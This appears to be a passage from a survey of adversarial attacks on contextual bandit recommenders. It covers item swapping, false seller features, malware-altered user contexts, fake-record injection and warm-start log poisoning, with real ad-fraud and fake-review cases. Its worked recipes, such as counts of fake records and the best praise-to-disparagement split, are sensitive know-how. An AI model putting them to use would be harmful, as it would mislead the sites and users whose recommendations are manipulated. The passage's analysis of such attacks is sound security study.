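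On Yelp, the reported attack success rate was 78.8% against NeuralUCB, which has no defence, and 66.0% against a neural version of Thompson sampling, whose random choices again made the attack less reliable. The rates were 58.2% and 53.4% against RobustBandit and R-NeuralUCB, two learners designed to tolerate corrupted data.

Changing individual components of the attack made it less damaging or easier to detect. Against R-NeuralUCB on Yelp, the full attack caused a regret of 673, compared with 134 for random changes to the context. Regret was 312 when the attacker tried 500 random changes on the substitute and used the best one, and 289 when she chose at random which visits to attack. A defence flagged 19% of the full attack's changes, 28% when she ignored concealment in choosing visits, and 42% when she attacked in every round.

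These amounts should be treated with caution because the paper's figures conflict. For the same data, learner and budget, the regret is 673 in one place and 393 in another. The advantage over the best earlier attack is a factor of 2.8 in the text, but between 1.3 and 1.9 in the detailed comparison of budgets. The success rate against R-NeuralUCB is 53.4% in one experiment and 42% in others. When the attacker acted in every round, the reported success rate was 51% and the regret was 721, although more than 2,000 successful attacks should have made the learner lose more than 2,000 rewards. The experiments make it plausible that an attacker can learn enough to attack from the learner's choices alone, but they do not show how much damage she would do.

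AdvBandit also requires more attacks over time than ConicAttack. The loss that Telikani and Gandomi can guarantee grows with the number of attacked rounds, so an attacker who wants lasting damage has to keep attacking. If she attacks a constant 4% of visits, the number of attacks grows in proportion to T, which fails the usual criterion for success. She no longer needs to see inside the learner, but she still needs to read and rewrite the features of every item on offer, for any visitor she selects. Someone who controls a single infected device can alter only that user's context.

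### Showing a different item from the one chosen

An attacker can also target the arm, the remaining field in the record. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) introduced an attacker who replaces the item the learner chose with another before the visitor sees it. The visitor responds to the replacement, but the learner attributes that response to the item it chose.

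The way a real site delivers items can allow an attacker to change which one the reader sees. On MSN, for example, the click report would not have shown the server that the reader had seen a different story from the one selected.

An attacker who swaps items has less control over the reward than one who alters it directly. She chooses which item the visitor sees, but the system records the visitor's real response, so she cannot simply set the reward to zero. Unlike an attacker who alters contexts, she acts after the system has chosen an item and does not have to predict its choice. Her attack cost is the number of rounds in which she makes a swap.

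Suppose the owner of the second-weakest of ten restaurant listings wants the top place. Her listing has a click rate of 2%, and the weakest has 1%. Whenever the site picks a rival, she swaps in the weakest listing. A no-regret algorithm then records a click rate of 1% for every rival and 2% for her listing, so it settles on hers. If she swapped in her own listing instead, visitors would see it in every round, but the algorithm would record 2% for all ten listings and keep choosing among them. She would then have to keep swapping in most rounds.

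The owner of the listing with the lowest click rate cannot use this method, because swapping in another real listing cannot make a rival's record worse than her own. Liu and Lai prove that an attacker limited to order log T swaps cannot make UCB choose the worst arm in all but order log T of the rounds. She could improve her own record by swapping in a better listing whenever the site picks hers, but visitors would then see that listing instead of hers.

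An attacker who does not know which item is worst can learn this during the attack. She sees which item each visitor actually saw, so her reward estimates are correct while the learner's are not. In Liu and Lai's attack, she swaps in the item with the lowest lower confidence bound (its average reward minus a margin for uncertainty). This reverses the rule in UCB, which picks the item with the highest upper confidence bound. Against UCB, the attack makes the learner choose the target item in all but order log T of the T rounds, using order log T swaps, provided the target is not the worst item.

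The factor in front of log T grows with the inverse square of the gap between the target and the worst arm. With σ = 1/2, the largest noise clicks can have, the bound is more than a million swaps for every listing on the restaurant site. It therefore guarantees nothing about the first million visits, though an attack might need far fewer swaps than the bound.

The worst item for one visitor may suit another, so if the attacker always swapped in the current visitor's worst item, no single set of weights would fit the false rewards. Liu and Lai's *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) solves this with an attack that randomly shows the visitor either the target item or the worst one, with the odds set so that the average reward is a fixed fraction of the target's.

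Suppose a visitor clicks the target 5% of the time and the worst item 1% of the time. If the fraction is 80%, the attacker needs an average click rate of 4%, so she shows the target in three swaps out of four and the worst item in the rest. Every rival then appears to have 80% of the target's click rate, a pattern that a linear model can fit exactly. An attacker who knows the true weights can do this to any no-regret learner. Against LinUCB, the number of swaps grows as (log T)², or as (log T)³ if she has to estimate the weights.

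Liu and Lai tested the version that estimates the weights in simulations with ten arms and one million rounds. Without an attack, the learners chose the target in less than 2% of rounds. With the attack, they chose it in between 82.5% of rounds (Thompson sampling on MovieLens) and 97.3% (ε-greedy on synthetic data). Thompson sampling had resisted ConicAttack on synthetic data, but under this attack it chose the target in 91.8% of rounds on synthetic data, because its random draws offer no protection when the attacker acts after the draw. The maximum number of swaps per run ranged from 27,000 to 175,000. The attack also succeeded against RobustBandit, one of the two corruption-tolerant learners in Telikani and Gandomi's tests.

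The targets in these simulations were rarely or never the worst item. When Liu and Lai made the target the worst item for a larger share of visitors, the number of swaps rose roughly in proportion to that share.

Liu and Lai rank rewards as the easiest of the three to exploit, followed by items and then contexts. The ranking follows from how much the attacker controls and when she has to act. It does not account for which part of a given site is easiest to reach, and an attacker may be able to alter contexts without breaking in.

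### Features that sellers and visitors supply

On many sites, sellers describe their own items, and the algorithm uses those descriptions as features. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) models this situation. Each arm belongs to a seller who wants it shown as often as possible and reports its features to the learner. The seller may report false features, but the rewards depend on the true ones. ConicAttack also combines a false context with a true reward, but in this model each seller can change only the description of her own item.

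One false description can make a recommender favor its worst item in every round. Suppose the restaurant site scores its ten listings on a single feature with true values from 1 to 10, and each point adds one percentage point to the click rate. The site runs LinUCB and learns one weight for all listings. The owner of the weakest listing reports a value of 11. The predicted reward and the exploration bonus are both proportional to the reported value, so her listing always has the highest index, whatever weight the site learns.

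The site would then show the weakest listing on all million visits and lose 90,000 clicks. The records would not look suspicious, because the learned weight would settle at about 0.09 percentage points per point, which predicts a click rate of 1% for her listing and matches the actual rate. The site would discover the error only if it also showed other listings, for example in random rounds. A bandit that ignored the descriptions and kept a separate average for each listing would avoid the problem, but it would have to learn the click rate of every new listing from scratch.

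Other sellers can exaggerate too. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* focuses on Nash equilibria, in which no seller could get her item shown more often by changing her reports while the others kept theirs. The site's learner has to keep regret low without ever observing a true feature.

Visitors can also supply false contexts when a site asks them about themselves. In *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025), each arriving user reports her own context and may lie to get a better recommendation in that round, for instance to avoid having an unproven item tested on her. The paper gives a variant of Thompson sampling under which users gain nothing by lying, with regret of order log T. This guarantee assumes that users care only about their own recommendations, so it does not cover a visitor who lies to promote a particular restaurant.

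## Controlling the device of a real user

An attacker who controls a visitor's device can also make it send a site a false context without the visitor's knowledge. The infected user is a real person with a genuine account, history and tastes. The malware works inside sessions that the person has opened, so valid keys do not protect the site. Garcelon and colleagues consider this attacker because authentication and cryptography generally protect the channels that a man in the middle would have to break into.

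### Three grades of control

With profile control, the attacker changes only what the site receives about the user, such as cookies or browsing history, and the user still does the clicking. How much the attacker can change depends on where the site keeps its data. If a cookie holds the history itself, she can rewrite it. If the cookie holds only an identifier and the history is on the site's server, she can delete the cookie to make the user look new, but she cannot fabricate a history.

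An attacker with click control can also produce clicks while the user is logged in. This lets her falsify rewards, and she can build up a false history on the server by browsing.

An attacker with unattended control can also use the device while its owner is away or busy, so the number of visits depends on the attacker rather than on the owner's habits.

Garcelon and colleagues study attackers who control a user's profile. They believe altered cookies would be harder for a site to detect than altered clicks, but they do not test this.

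### The smallest false profile that works

Before each visit by the infected user, the attacker looks for the false context closest to the true one that makes LinUCB choose a target arm. If x is the true context and y the change, she solves this problem:

minimise the length of y, subject to: highest index of any rival at x + y, plus ξ ≤ highest index of any target at x + y

Here ξ is a small positive margin. A small change keeps the attack cost low and is less likely to attract attention. Once LinUCB has chosen the target, the user responds to it according to his real tastes.

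Suppose the restaurant site describes each visitor with a context of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how much he has lately looked at lunch places and one for dinner places. Each listing has a lunch weight and a dinner weight. Its click rate in percent is the lunch weight times the visitor's lunch number, plus the dinner weight times his dinner number. Café A has weights (9, 1) and restaurant E has (6, 7). A visitor who looks only at lunch places has the context (1, 0), so he clicks A 9% of the time and E 6%.

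The owner of E has infected this visitor's computer. If the site's estimates are accurate and its exploration bonuses negligible, A and E tie at the context (0.8, 0.4), each with a predicted click rate of 7.6%. The smallest change that makes LinUCB show E moves the context just past this point, for example to (0.8, 0.41). The visitor still clicks E 6% of the time when it is shown.

### Which items an attacker can force

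For some items no false profile works. The diagram places five listings by their weights.

```
dinner weight
  9 |  B
  8 |  .  .
  7 |  .     .        E
  6 |  .        .
  5 |  .           .
  4 |  .              .
  3 |  .     D           .
  2 |  .                    .
  1 |  C  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  A
    +-----------------------------
       1     3     5     7     9   lunch weight
```

A, B and C are the rivals, and D and E are two possible targets, considered one at a time. The dotted triangle is the convex hull of the rivals, the area that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose.

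D lies inside the triangle, so its weights are an average of the rivals' weights, made up of a quarter of A's, a quarter of B's and half of C's. For any context, D's predicted click rate is the same average of the rivals' predicted rates. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so D is a dominated item, meaning that at least one rival matches or beats it whatever profile the attacker invents. E lies outside the triangle, so a straight line can separate it from all three rivals. A context that is perpendicular to that line and points away from the triangle gives E the highest predicted click rate.

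Because LinUCB can only estimate the weights, it uses a region of plausible weights for each arm, which is an ellipse in two dimensions. The arm's index is the highest reward predicted by any weights in that region. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the attacker can make LinUCB select a target arm if and only if some plausible weights of a target arm lie outside the convex hull of all the plausible weights of the other arms.

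An attacker can therefore force the site to show a dominated item while the item is still new. Suppose the site has accurate estimates of the weights for A, B and C, but D's plausible weights fill a circle of radius 3. Part of that circle extends beyond the line from A to B, and at the context (0.5, 0.5) D's index is about 5.1, compared with 5 for A and B. Each time the attacker forces the site to show D, the site gains a record and the circle shrinks, until no false context can make the site show D.

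If the target is the best arm for some regular visitors, the condition nearly always holds on a site that is not under attack. LinUCB would lose reward whenever such a visitor arrived and the condition failed, so its regret guarantee limits the number of such rounds to order √T. Garcelon and colleagues could not extend this result to a site under attack, because false contexts invalidate the regions of plausible weights.

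The theorem also allows contexts that no real visitor could have. Listing C is never the best choice for a visitor with features between 0 and 1, yet it is a corner of the triangle. A context of (−1, −1) would give A and B predicted rates of −10% and C −2%, so the system would recommend C. A site that rejected negative values would block this attack. If the attacker reverses the sign of every feature, the worst item for any visitor becomes the best, so that item is never dominated in the theorem's terms.

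### Results for one infected user

Garcelon and colleagues simulated each attack 40 times, with a million rounds per simulation. They write that visitors came with equal probability from a set of 100 contexts, and that the attacker could alter only one of them, chosen at random. The attacker could therefore affect about 1% of visits, though their appendix gives 10 contexts for the synthetic data, which would raise this to 10%. The target arm was the one with the lowest true average reward for the infected user.

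The full attack on LinUCB solves the problem above, but this is slow because the constraint is not convex. A relaxed version replaces the target's region of plausible weights with the best estimate at its centre. This makes the problem convex and much faster to solve, but the attacker can no longer use the target's exploration bonus. The table shows how often each algorithm chose the target, with and without an attack.

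| Algorithm and attack | Synthetic data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.39% |
| LinUCB, relaxed attack | 13.76% | 97.81% | 4.09% |
| LinUCB, full attack | 88.30% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| ε-greedy, no attack | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| ε-greedy, full attack | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| Linear Thompson sampling, no attack | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Linear Thompson sampling, relaxed attack | 18.21% | 80.48% | 5.56% |

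Garcelon and colleagues attribute the good results on Jester to the position of its items. Only 5% of Jester's weight vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others, compared with 8% for MovieLens and 20% for the synthetic data. The difference between 5% and 8% looks too small to explain a fall from 97.81% to 4.09%. The convex hull percentages also cover all items, whereas every target in the tests was the worst item for some user and so lay outside the hull of the true weights.

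A shortage of records is a more likely cause. Ridge regression pulls the weights of an item with few records towards zero, and zero is also plausible for every other item with few records. The relaxed attack then has no solution, so the target does not appear and its estimate stays near zero. The full attack avoids this problem because a rarely shown target has a wide region of plausible weights. MovieLens supplied 3,794 films and Jester only 40 jokes, so if the simulation used all the films, most of them would have had few records.

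The targets were never truly dominated, so the tests do not show how well domination protects an item's rivals in practice. The search also put no limits on the false context, so the success rates could be lower on a site that checks the range of its inputs.

Thompson sampling chooses partly at random, so the attacker cannot guarantee any single choice. In the attack designed by Garcelon and colleagues, she looks for a context that gives the target arm at least a 95% chance of being chosen. Their method divides the remaining 5% equally among the other arms, so if there are nine, each may beat the target with a probability of at most about 0.56%. This attack required larger changes to the context than any other they tested, and it usually failed on two of the three datasets.

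For all three algorithms, the total size of the changes grew in proportion to T. The attacker has to disguise the user again on every visit, because the attack exploits the learner's estimates without changing them to favor the target. A single infected user also makes up a fixed share of the visits, so the attack cannot meet the usual criterion for success.

### What the attacker has to know

These are white-box attacks. On every visit, the attacker needs the learner's current estimates for all arms and, against LinUCB and Thompson sampling, the uncertainty of those estimates. Malware on a home computer does not give her this information, which is stored on the site's servers.

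Telikani and Gandomi replaced this knowledge with a substitute model, which needs data from the last 400 rounds. Their attacker collects this data from all visitors, but an attacker with one infected device sees only that user's visits. At five visits a day, collecting 400 rounds would take 80 days, and the learner would have changed by then.

The attacker could instead try different profiles on the infected device and keep those that get her item recommended. She would not need a model of the learner, but each trial requires a visit, and a user whose profile keeps changing may look suspicious. Neither group tested this approach.

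### Harm to the infected user and to everyone else

The direct harm is the reward lost on the infected users' own visits, and their share of all visits limits it. If 1% of a million visits come from infected lunch-goers who see E instead of A, the click rate falls by 3 percentage points on those 10,000 visits, and the site loses 300 clicks. One person makes up far less than 1% of the visits to a large site. If a simulation picked users at random from all 162,539 in the MovieLens data, a given user would appear about six times in a million rounds.

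The attack can also harm other users, because all visits train the same model. With profile control, this side effect tends to hurt the attacker's own item. The infected lunch-goer appears to the learner as a visitor with the context (0.8, 0.41). Genuine visitors with that context click E 7.67% of the time, but he clicks it only 6% of the time. E leads A by just 0.06 percentage points at that context. If the learner kept a separate average for each context, the lead would vanish once about 4% of E's records there came from infected users. The attacker would then need a larger change to the profile, and genuine visitors with this context would see A instead of the slightly better E.

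LinUCB does not keep separate averages, so the false records also shift E's predicted click rate for other visitors. Garcelon and colleagues did not measure this effect. They expected it to depend on how often the infected user visits, which their attacker does not control, so they focused on whether the attack is feasible and gave no bound on regret.

An attacker who controls clicks can benefit from the spillover. At the context (0.5, 0.5), D has a true click rate of 3%, while A and B have 5%. Suppose infected devices adopt this profile and click D whenever it appears. If the learner keeps a separate average for visitors with this profile and explores little, D's recorded rate reaches 5% once about 2% of its records are false clicks. The learner then shows D to genuine visitors as well. They click it only 3% of the time, which lowers the average, so the attacker has to keep clicking.

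The two effects balance at between 47 and 48 showings to genuine visitors for each false click. Each showing lowers the chance of a real click by 2 percentage points, so the site loses about one real click for each false one. Ten thousand false clicks could make the site show D to genuine visitors about 475,000 times and lose about 9,500 clicks, compared with the 300 lost when infected lunch-goers saw E instead of A. With unattended control, the attacker can also decide how many false clicks to send. A site would need to limit each account's influence to guarantee low regret when some of its users are malicious.

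### Are purchases harder to forge than clicks?

Garcelon and colleagues suggest that an attacker who controls a device cannot easily alter the reward when the reward is a purchase. A fake purchase requires a payment, and the charge and the parcel may alert the victim.

*Divide and conquer*, a 2026 Securelist report from the security company Kaspersky, describes Keenadu, a backdoor in the firmware of Android tablets that loads itself into every app. One of its modules targets the shopping apps of Amazon, SHEIN and Temu and can download further code. Kaspersky could not obtain that code, but owners of infected tablets reported online that items had appeared in their shopping carts. There is no evidence of a forged purchase. A recommender that counts items added to a cart as rewards may therefore be easier to manipulate than one that counts only sales.

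Malware could block a purchase more easily than it could fake one, for example by making the checkout page fail whenever the user tries to buy a rival item. But if infected users make up 1% of buyers, blocking all their purchases lowers a rival item's recorded purchase rate by only 1%, for example from 10% to 9.9%. Fake purchases would have far more effect. If one visitor in a thousand normally buys an item, one fake purchase per thousand showings doubles its recorded rate. Using purchases as rewards therefore helps protect the system, because the fake purchases that would help this attacker most are harder to produce.

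The protection is weaker when the site relies on the user's device to report what led to a purchase. Affiliate fraud exploits this by claiming commission on other people's sales. Helme's *amazing refresh a malicious chrome extension running malware in the browser* describes an extension that intercepts every click on a link and sends those that lead to certain shops through a tracking service. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* reports that browser extensions with 4.3 million downloads committed similar fraud on eBay and Amazon.

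In such cases, the credit for a genuine purchase can be false. Similarly, when the owner installs an app, a Keenadu module sends the advertising platform false evidence that the installation followed a click on an advertisement. If a recommender counted any purchase after a click on a recommendation, and relied on the browser to report which recommendation was clicked, malware could credit real purchases to the target arm. The site could prevent this by checking the browser's report against its own log of the recommendations it showed.

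Attackers can also pay with stolen cards, and infected devices help because their internet addresses belong to ordinary homes. Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) warns that payment-security staff may see stolen cards being tried from what looks like a living room. So although purchases are harder to forge than clicks, a site still has to check them for fraud before it learns from them.

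### Infected devices in practice

Malwarebytes' *Adult sites trick users into Liking Facebook posts using a clickjack Trojan* (2025) describes a campaign that used malware on people's devices to promote Facebook posts linking to adult websites, and so change what other users saw. Some visitors to those sites received an SVG image file, which can contain program code. Opening the file started a script that fetched a second script, which silently clicked "Like" on the attackers' posts. The attack worked only if the visitor was logged in to Facebook, which makes it a case of click control.

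Malwarebytes says the motive was that posts with more Likes are more likely to appear in people's feeds. Its researchers became suspicious because people rarely Like such posts, since others can see their names, yet one post had 201 Likes and similar reactions. The researchers found many web pages involved, but they do not say how many users the malware infected or how many more people saw the posts. The case shows that attackers have used infected users to try to influence a feed's ranking, but not how well this worked or whether the ranking used a bandit algorithm.

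Most of the larger operations aim to make money from advertising. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers used Keenadu mainly for advertising fraud. According to Securelist, 13,715 users of Kaspersky's products encountered Keenadu or its modules. Keenadu placed modules inside the YouTube and Facebook apps, where an attacker could in principle have falsified feedback to two of the largest recommenders. But the code that Kaspersky obtained from these modules clicked advertisements on websites about games, recipes and news. Another module redirected searches typed into Chrome to a different search engine.

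BADBOX 3.0 shows how much traffic unattended devices can produce. HUMAN Security's *HUMAN Disrupts BADBOX 3.0, an Ad Fraud Operation Running Inside Cheap Consumer* (2026) reports that infected TV boxes played video advertisements in windows their owners could not see, and at the peak sent roughly 40 billion requests a day offering advertising space for sale. Digiday's *The Rundown* cautions that these were offers, not paid advertisements. An industry consultant told Digiday that only about 2% of the offers his firm had audited on internet-connected televisions led to an advertisement.

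Fuyao, another network of infected TV boxes, came closer to attacking a recommender because its malware can click on content recommendation widgets as well as advertisements. Falé's *The Fuyao Enterprise*, written for the security company Bitsight, describes how the boxes visit the operators' own websites and click on advertisements there. Help Net Security's *Criminals used AI and children's coding software to build a multimillion-dollar ad* (2026) explains that the malware uses image recognition to find a banner or widget on the screen and click it as a person would.

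The boxes also send a false context. Each one imitates a phone because the websites show advertisements only to visitors who appear to be using one. Unlike the attack of Garcelon and colleagues, this doesn't require knowing a learner's estimates, because the operators wrote the websites' rule themselves.

Fuyao's size is uncertain. Its operators advertise more than 120,000 devices, while Bitsight counted about 38,000 device identifiers in 24 hours, some of which may have been false. Krebs on Security (2026) reports Bitsight's estimate that the 38,000 would bring in close to $50,000 a day, and notes that the data came from only one of the group's older internet domains. Even the lower number of devices could send a great many false clicks to the companies that supply the widgets. The operators wanted the payment for each click, but the clicks would also have been false rewards for any recommender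 that learned from them. Bitsight's figures don't measure how much this changed what other readers saw.

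## Fake accounts and injected records

An attacker who can open her own accounts does not need anyone else's device. In an injection attack, she adds records without changing any genuine feedback. Each record contains an item and a reward. The item can be anything in the catalogue, whether or not the system has just recommended it, but the reward must be one a real user could give, such as a click or a rating of one to five stars.

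Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) introduced this threat model for bandits in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*. They consider it more realistic than altering rewards because an attacker can register fake diners but cannot keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real ones. She cannot erase a click on a rival, only outnumber it with fake records, but she can act before the system shows the rival. The attack cost is the number of fake records.

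The model fits review sites best, because their users can rate anything. It fits MSN's system less well. Each click report there included the key of a logged decision, so a fake account could respond only to the story the system had picked for it.

### Many accounts, one owner

The attacker chooses every record a fake account sends, whereas an infected user's real responses reflect his own tastes and can work against her if she controls only his profile. A fake account may be easier to spot, though, because it lacks an infected user's years of ordinary activity. The number of infected users depends on how many devices the malware reaches, while the number of fake accounts depends on how much the attacker will spend to meet the site's registration requirements, such as a phone number or a first purchase.

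In a Sybil attack, one party presents itself as many. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed the problem for peer-to-peer networks, which guard against faulty members by giving the same task to several computers. That protection fails if one party secretly runs most of those computers. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. A recommender has a central authority, its operator, so the result does not rule out a defence. The operator still has to decide how much proof of identity to demand from new users.

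One unfair reviewer has little effect on a restaurant's recorded average because many other people also rate it, but fake accounts remove that protection. Suppose a site has 10,000 real users. An attacker who puts malware on 100 of their devices has a malicious share α of 1%, but if she opens 10,000 fake accounts instead, α is 50%.

### Keeping a rival hidden

Zeng and colleagues' attacks add low-reward records to each rival until its recorded average is well below the target's. UCB then keeps the rival hidden without further action by the attacker, because the rival's average doesn't change while it is hidden and its exploration bonus grows very slowly.

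Zeng and colleagues compare the rival's average with a cautious estimate of the target's average, which is the recorded average minus a margin for sampling error. Suppose the rival has n records and its average is at least 3σδ₀ below that estimate, where σ is the noise level that UCB assumes and δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses. The rival's bonus is 3σ√(log t / n), so it cannot close the gap before round

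t = exp(n × δ₀²)

The number of rounds for which the rival stays hidden grows exponentially with n, the number of records it has. With δ₀ = 0.2, 173 records keep it hidden until about round 1,000, and 346 records until about round 1,000,000. Fake records count towards n like genuine ones, so each fake record with a low reward lowers the rival's average and also shrinks its bonus.

Suppose the restaurant site asks visitors whether they like the listing at the top of the page, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. An established restaurant has an average of 0.5 over 20,000 records. A new rival, which 80% of visitors like, has appeared at the top 346 times and received about 277 likes. The owner of the established restaurant wants to keep the rival out of that top spot.

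With σ = 0.5 and δ₀ = 0.2, the required gap is 0.3. The margin for sampling error is about 0.05, so the owner has to push the rival's average down to 0.15. The lowest valid reward is 0, and the recipe calls for about 1,500 records with that reward. If the site accepted any number as a reward, a single record of −225 would be enough. The recipe uses more zeros than necessary, because adding so many records also shrinks the rival's bonus. About 660 would keep the rival hidden for a million rounds.

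The attacker can add all the zeros at once, but a sudden flood of dislikes might set off an alarm, so Zeng and colleagues also describe an attack in small batches with a wait after each. They set the wait so that the rival's index stays below the target's until the next batch arrives. The site therefore never shows the rival during the wait, and no genuine likes dilute the fake records.

This works only if the first batch is large enough to hide the new rival restaurant, which takes more than 600 zeros. Ten zeros would lower the rival's average from 0.80 to 0.78, and the site would keep showing it. If the owner sent smaller batches, genuine likes would keep arriving between them, and she would need more than six zeros for every ten visitors who saw the rival to bring its average below her own restaurant's.

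Genuine feedback can also come from people who never saw the recommendation, such as diners who found the restaurant on their own and rated it. Zeng and colleagues note that if this feedback grows in proportion to T, the number of fake records may have to do so too. It is therefore hard for an attacker to stop the system from recommending a popular restaurant that steadily receives such ratings.

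The argument extends to any algorithm that shows a consistently trailing item only a limited number of times, including Thompson sampling and ε-greedy with a shrinking ε. If ε stays fixed, as it did on MSN, the algorithm keeps showing rival items at random and collecting genuine records for them, so the attacker has to keep injecting enough fake records to outnumber the genuine ones.

### Whether valid ratings are enough

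The proof for UCB requires the lowest valid reward to be far below the target's true average. The required distance is 3β(1) + 3σδ₀, where

β(N) = √((2σ²/N) × log(π²KN²/3δ))

is the possible sampling error after N records and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For σ = 0.5, K = 10 and δ = 0.1, the term 3β(1) alone is about 5.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no target can be that far above the minimum, so the condition never holds.

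Zeng and colleagues say that a weaker condition is enough in practice. At the round of the injection, the lowest valid reward has to be below the target's cautious estimate by some fixed margin. With an average reward of 0.5 and a margin of 0.3, the target needs about 980 records of its own to meet this condition. The weakest listing on the restaurant site, which draws clicks from 1% of visitors, would need about 650,000 records even with no margin, and this version of UCB would show it only a few thousand times in a million visits. The guarantee therefore never covers the owner with the worst product, who is the most common example in this subject.

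Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens. The target was the least popular film, and each batch contained up to ten fake records. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time, whether the attacker sent the fake records all at once or in batches. When the attacker sent the same number of equally bad records at random times, UCB chose the target 0.02% of the time.

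These results are hard to explain if the fake rewards were between 0 and 1. A share of 0.02% means UCB showed the target about 200 times. With 200 records, the margin for sampling error is 0.41, and the test's settings add another 0.3. Fake rewards of zero could therefore lower a rival's average enough only if the target's average was above 0.71. But UCB would have shown a film with that average more than 350 times, because no rival can have an average above 1. The test probably allowed fake rewards below zero, which a site that counts likes or stars would reject.

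The same doubt applies to the paper's test on Thompson sampling, where an average of fewer than 18 fake records made the algorithm choose the target in 99.99% of a million rounds. That attack needs fake rewards below about −1.8, according to the paper's formula. The tests support the mechanism, but they do not show that a few valid ratings can take over a recommender.

Under this threat model, an attacker who must submit valid ratings can also give the target high ratings. The attacks that Zeng and colleagues designed in 2025 only give low ratings to its competitors.

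### Poisoning a warm start

Operators often warm-start a new recommender by training it on a log of past interactions before launch. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who adds fake records to this log and has no access afterwards. She knows the algorithm, the horizon and the genuine part of the log. She wants UCB to show the target in every round after launch.

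The hardest target is an item whose true average reward is close to the lowest valid value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. After launch, visitors see the item in every round and almost always give it a reward of 0, which lowers the average that the fake records raised. For that average to still be ρ after T records, the attacker needs about ρT fake records with a reward of 1.

The height ρ also determines how many fake records each rival needs. The attacker can fill a rival's record with zeros until its average is almost zero, but its bonus must also stay below ρ until the end. That takes about 9σ² log T / ρ² records for each of the K − 1 rivals. The total number of fake records is therefore about

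ρT + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ²

The first term counts the records that praise the target, and the second counts those that disparage its rivals. Raising ρ by 1% adds 1% to the first and removes about 2% of the second. The total is smallest when these changes cancel, which happens when the first term is twice the second. An optimal attack therefore uses two thirds of its records to praise the target. Zeng and colleagues prove that for a nearly worthless target, any attack on UCB that uses the fewest possible records must come close to this split.

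On the restaurant site, with ten listings, a million records in total and σ = 0.5, the attacker needs the fewest fake records when ρ is about 0.08. She then needs about 82,000 fake clicks on her own listing and 41,000 fake non-clicks on the others, or some 4,600 for each rival. Before rounding, the total is nearly 124,000. If she knew for certain that her listing's true click rate was 1%, she could count on its real clicks and would need about 10,000 fewer fake ones.

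The remaining 876,000 records come from real visitors, all of whom see the weakest listing. The site loses about 79,000 clicks compared with always showing the best one, or less than one click per fake record.

An attacker needs far fewer injected records to promote a better target. If the target's true average reward is 0.3, genuine rewards keep its average up after launch, so the attacker needs only one favorable record for it, plus about 330 zero-reward records for each rival to shrink the rivals' bonuses. This table compares the two cases for ten items and σ = 0.5.

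| Records in total | Fake records for a nearly worthless target | Share of all records | Fake records for a target with an average of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 25% | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 124,000 | 12% | 3,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 604,000 | 6% | 3,600 |

In both cases the attack cost grows more slowly than T, so both attacks succeed by the usual criterion. But for the worthless target, the cost grows roughly as T^(2/3), and one record in eight is still fake after a million records. An attack with sublinear cost can therefore require far more fake records than an attacker can afford or hide.

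The lower figures are for an attacker who knows how good her target is. The attack uses a cautious estimate of the target's average, and getting that estimate to within 0.05 of the recorded average takes about 21,000 genuine records. With only a handful of genuine records, the estimate drops to zero, and the attack uses as many fake records as it would for a worthless item. An attacker who relied on her own sales figures instead could send the smaller number of fake records, but she would risk failure.

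An attacker also needs fewer fake records when the algorithm explores less, because the rivals' bonuses are smaller from the start. With σ = 0.3 instead of 0.5, promoting the worthless target across a million records would take about 88,000 fake records.

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens, counting ratings of four stars or more as 1 and lower ratings as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which only 11 of its 669 raters had liked. In every run, UCB chose the film in every round after launch. Unlike the earlier tests, this one clearly used valid rewards.

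In a simulation run for comparison, an attacker stayed connected and changed every rival film's reward to zero as it came in. With ten films, UCB still chose rivals in almost half of the one million rounds. This attacker can lower the rivals' averages, but their exploration bonuses shrink only after the algorithm shows them, whereas fake records in the log shrink those bonuses before launch.

The test gives the attacker a great advantage because the log held only five genuine records for each film, or 50 for ten films. By the formula, an attack over a million records would add more than 120,000 fake ones. Nearly the whole log would then be fake, and an operator who compared its size with past traffic would notice. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their figures assume a small genuine log. More genuine records would make the averages harder to move, but they would also shrink the rivals'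 bonuses, which would help the attacker. It is not known which effect is larger.

The best split between praise and abuse depends on the algorithm. For Thompson sampling, the construction again devotes two thirds to praise, because the spread of the algorithm's random draws shrinks with the number of records in the same way as UCB's bonus. For ε-greedy, the share is half. Extra records don't reduce how often ε-greedy shows items at random, so the attacker can only add enough zeros to offset the rewards that rivals may earn in those rounds.

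### Bought reviews

Sellers have been manipulating ratings for years, and some of the best evidence comes from Amazon. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which He, Hollenbeck and others observed sellers recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups and reimbursing their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews.

Most earlier researchers could not observe fake reviews directly. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected data on the trade in fake reviews and tracked what happened to the products. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Amazon's Fake Review Response 94 Days Too Late?* reports that they found more than 20 groups trading in fake reviews, with an average of 16,000 members each and more than 500 posts a day. The data date from around 2020, so the size of the market may have changed a good deal since.

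In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers report that the seller usually refunds the price of the product, with taxes and fees, through PayPal and sometimes adds a commission of $5 to $10. At $5 apiece, the 82,000 favourable records in the restaurant example would cost over $400,000 in commissions alone. Fake clicks presumably cost far less than reviews that come with a purchase, so the price of an attack depends heavily on the type of reward a site learns from.

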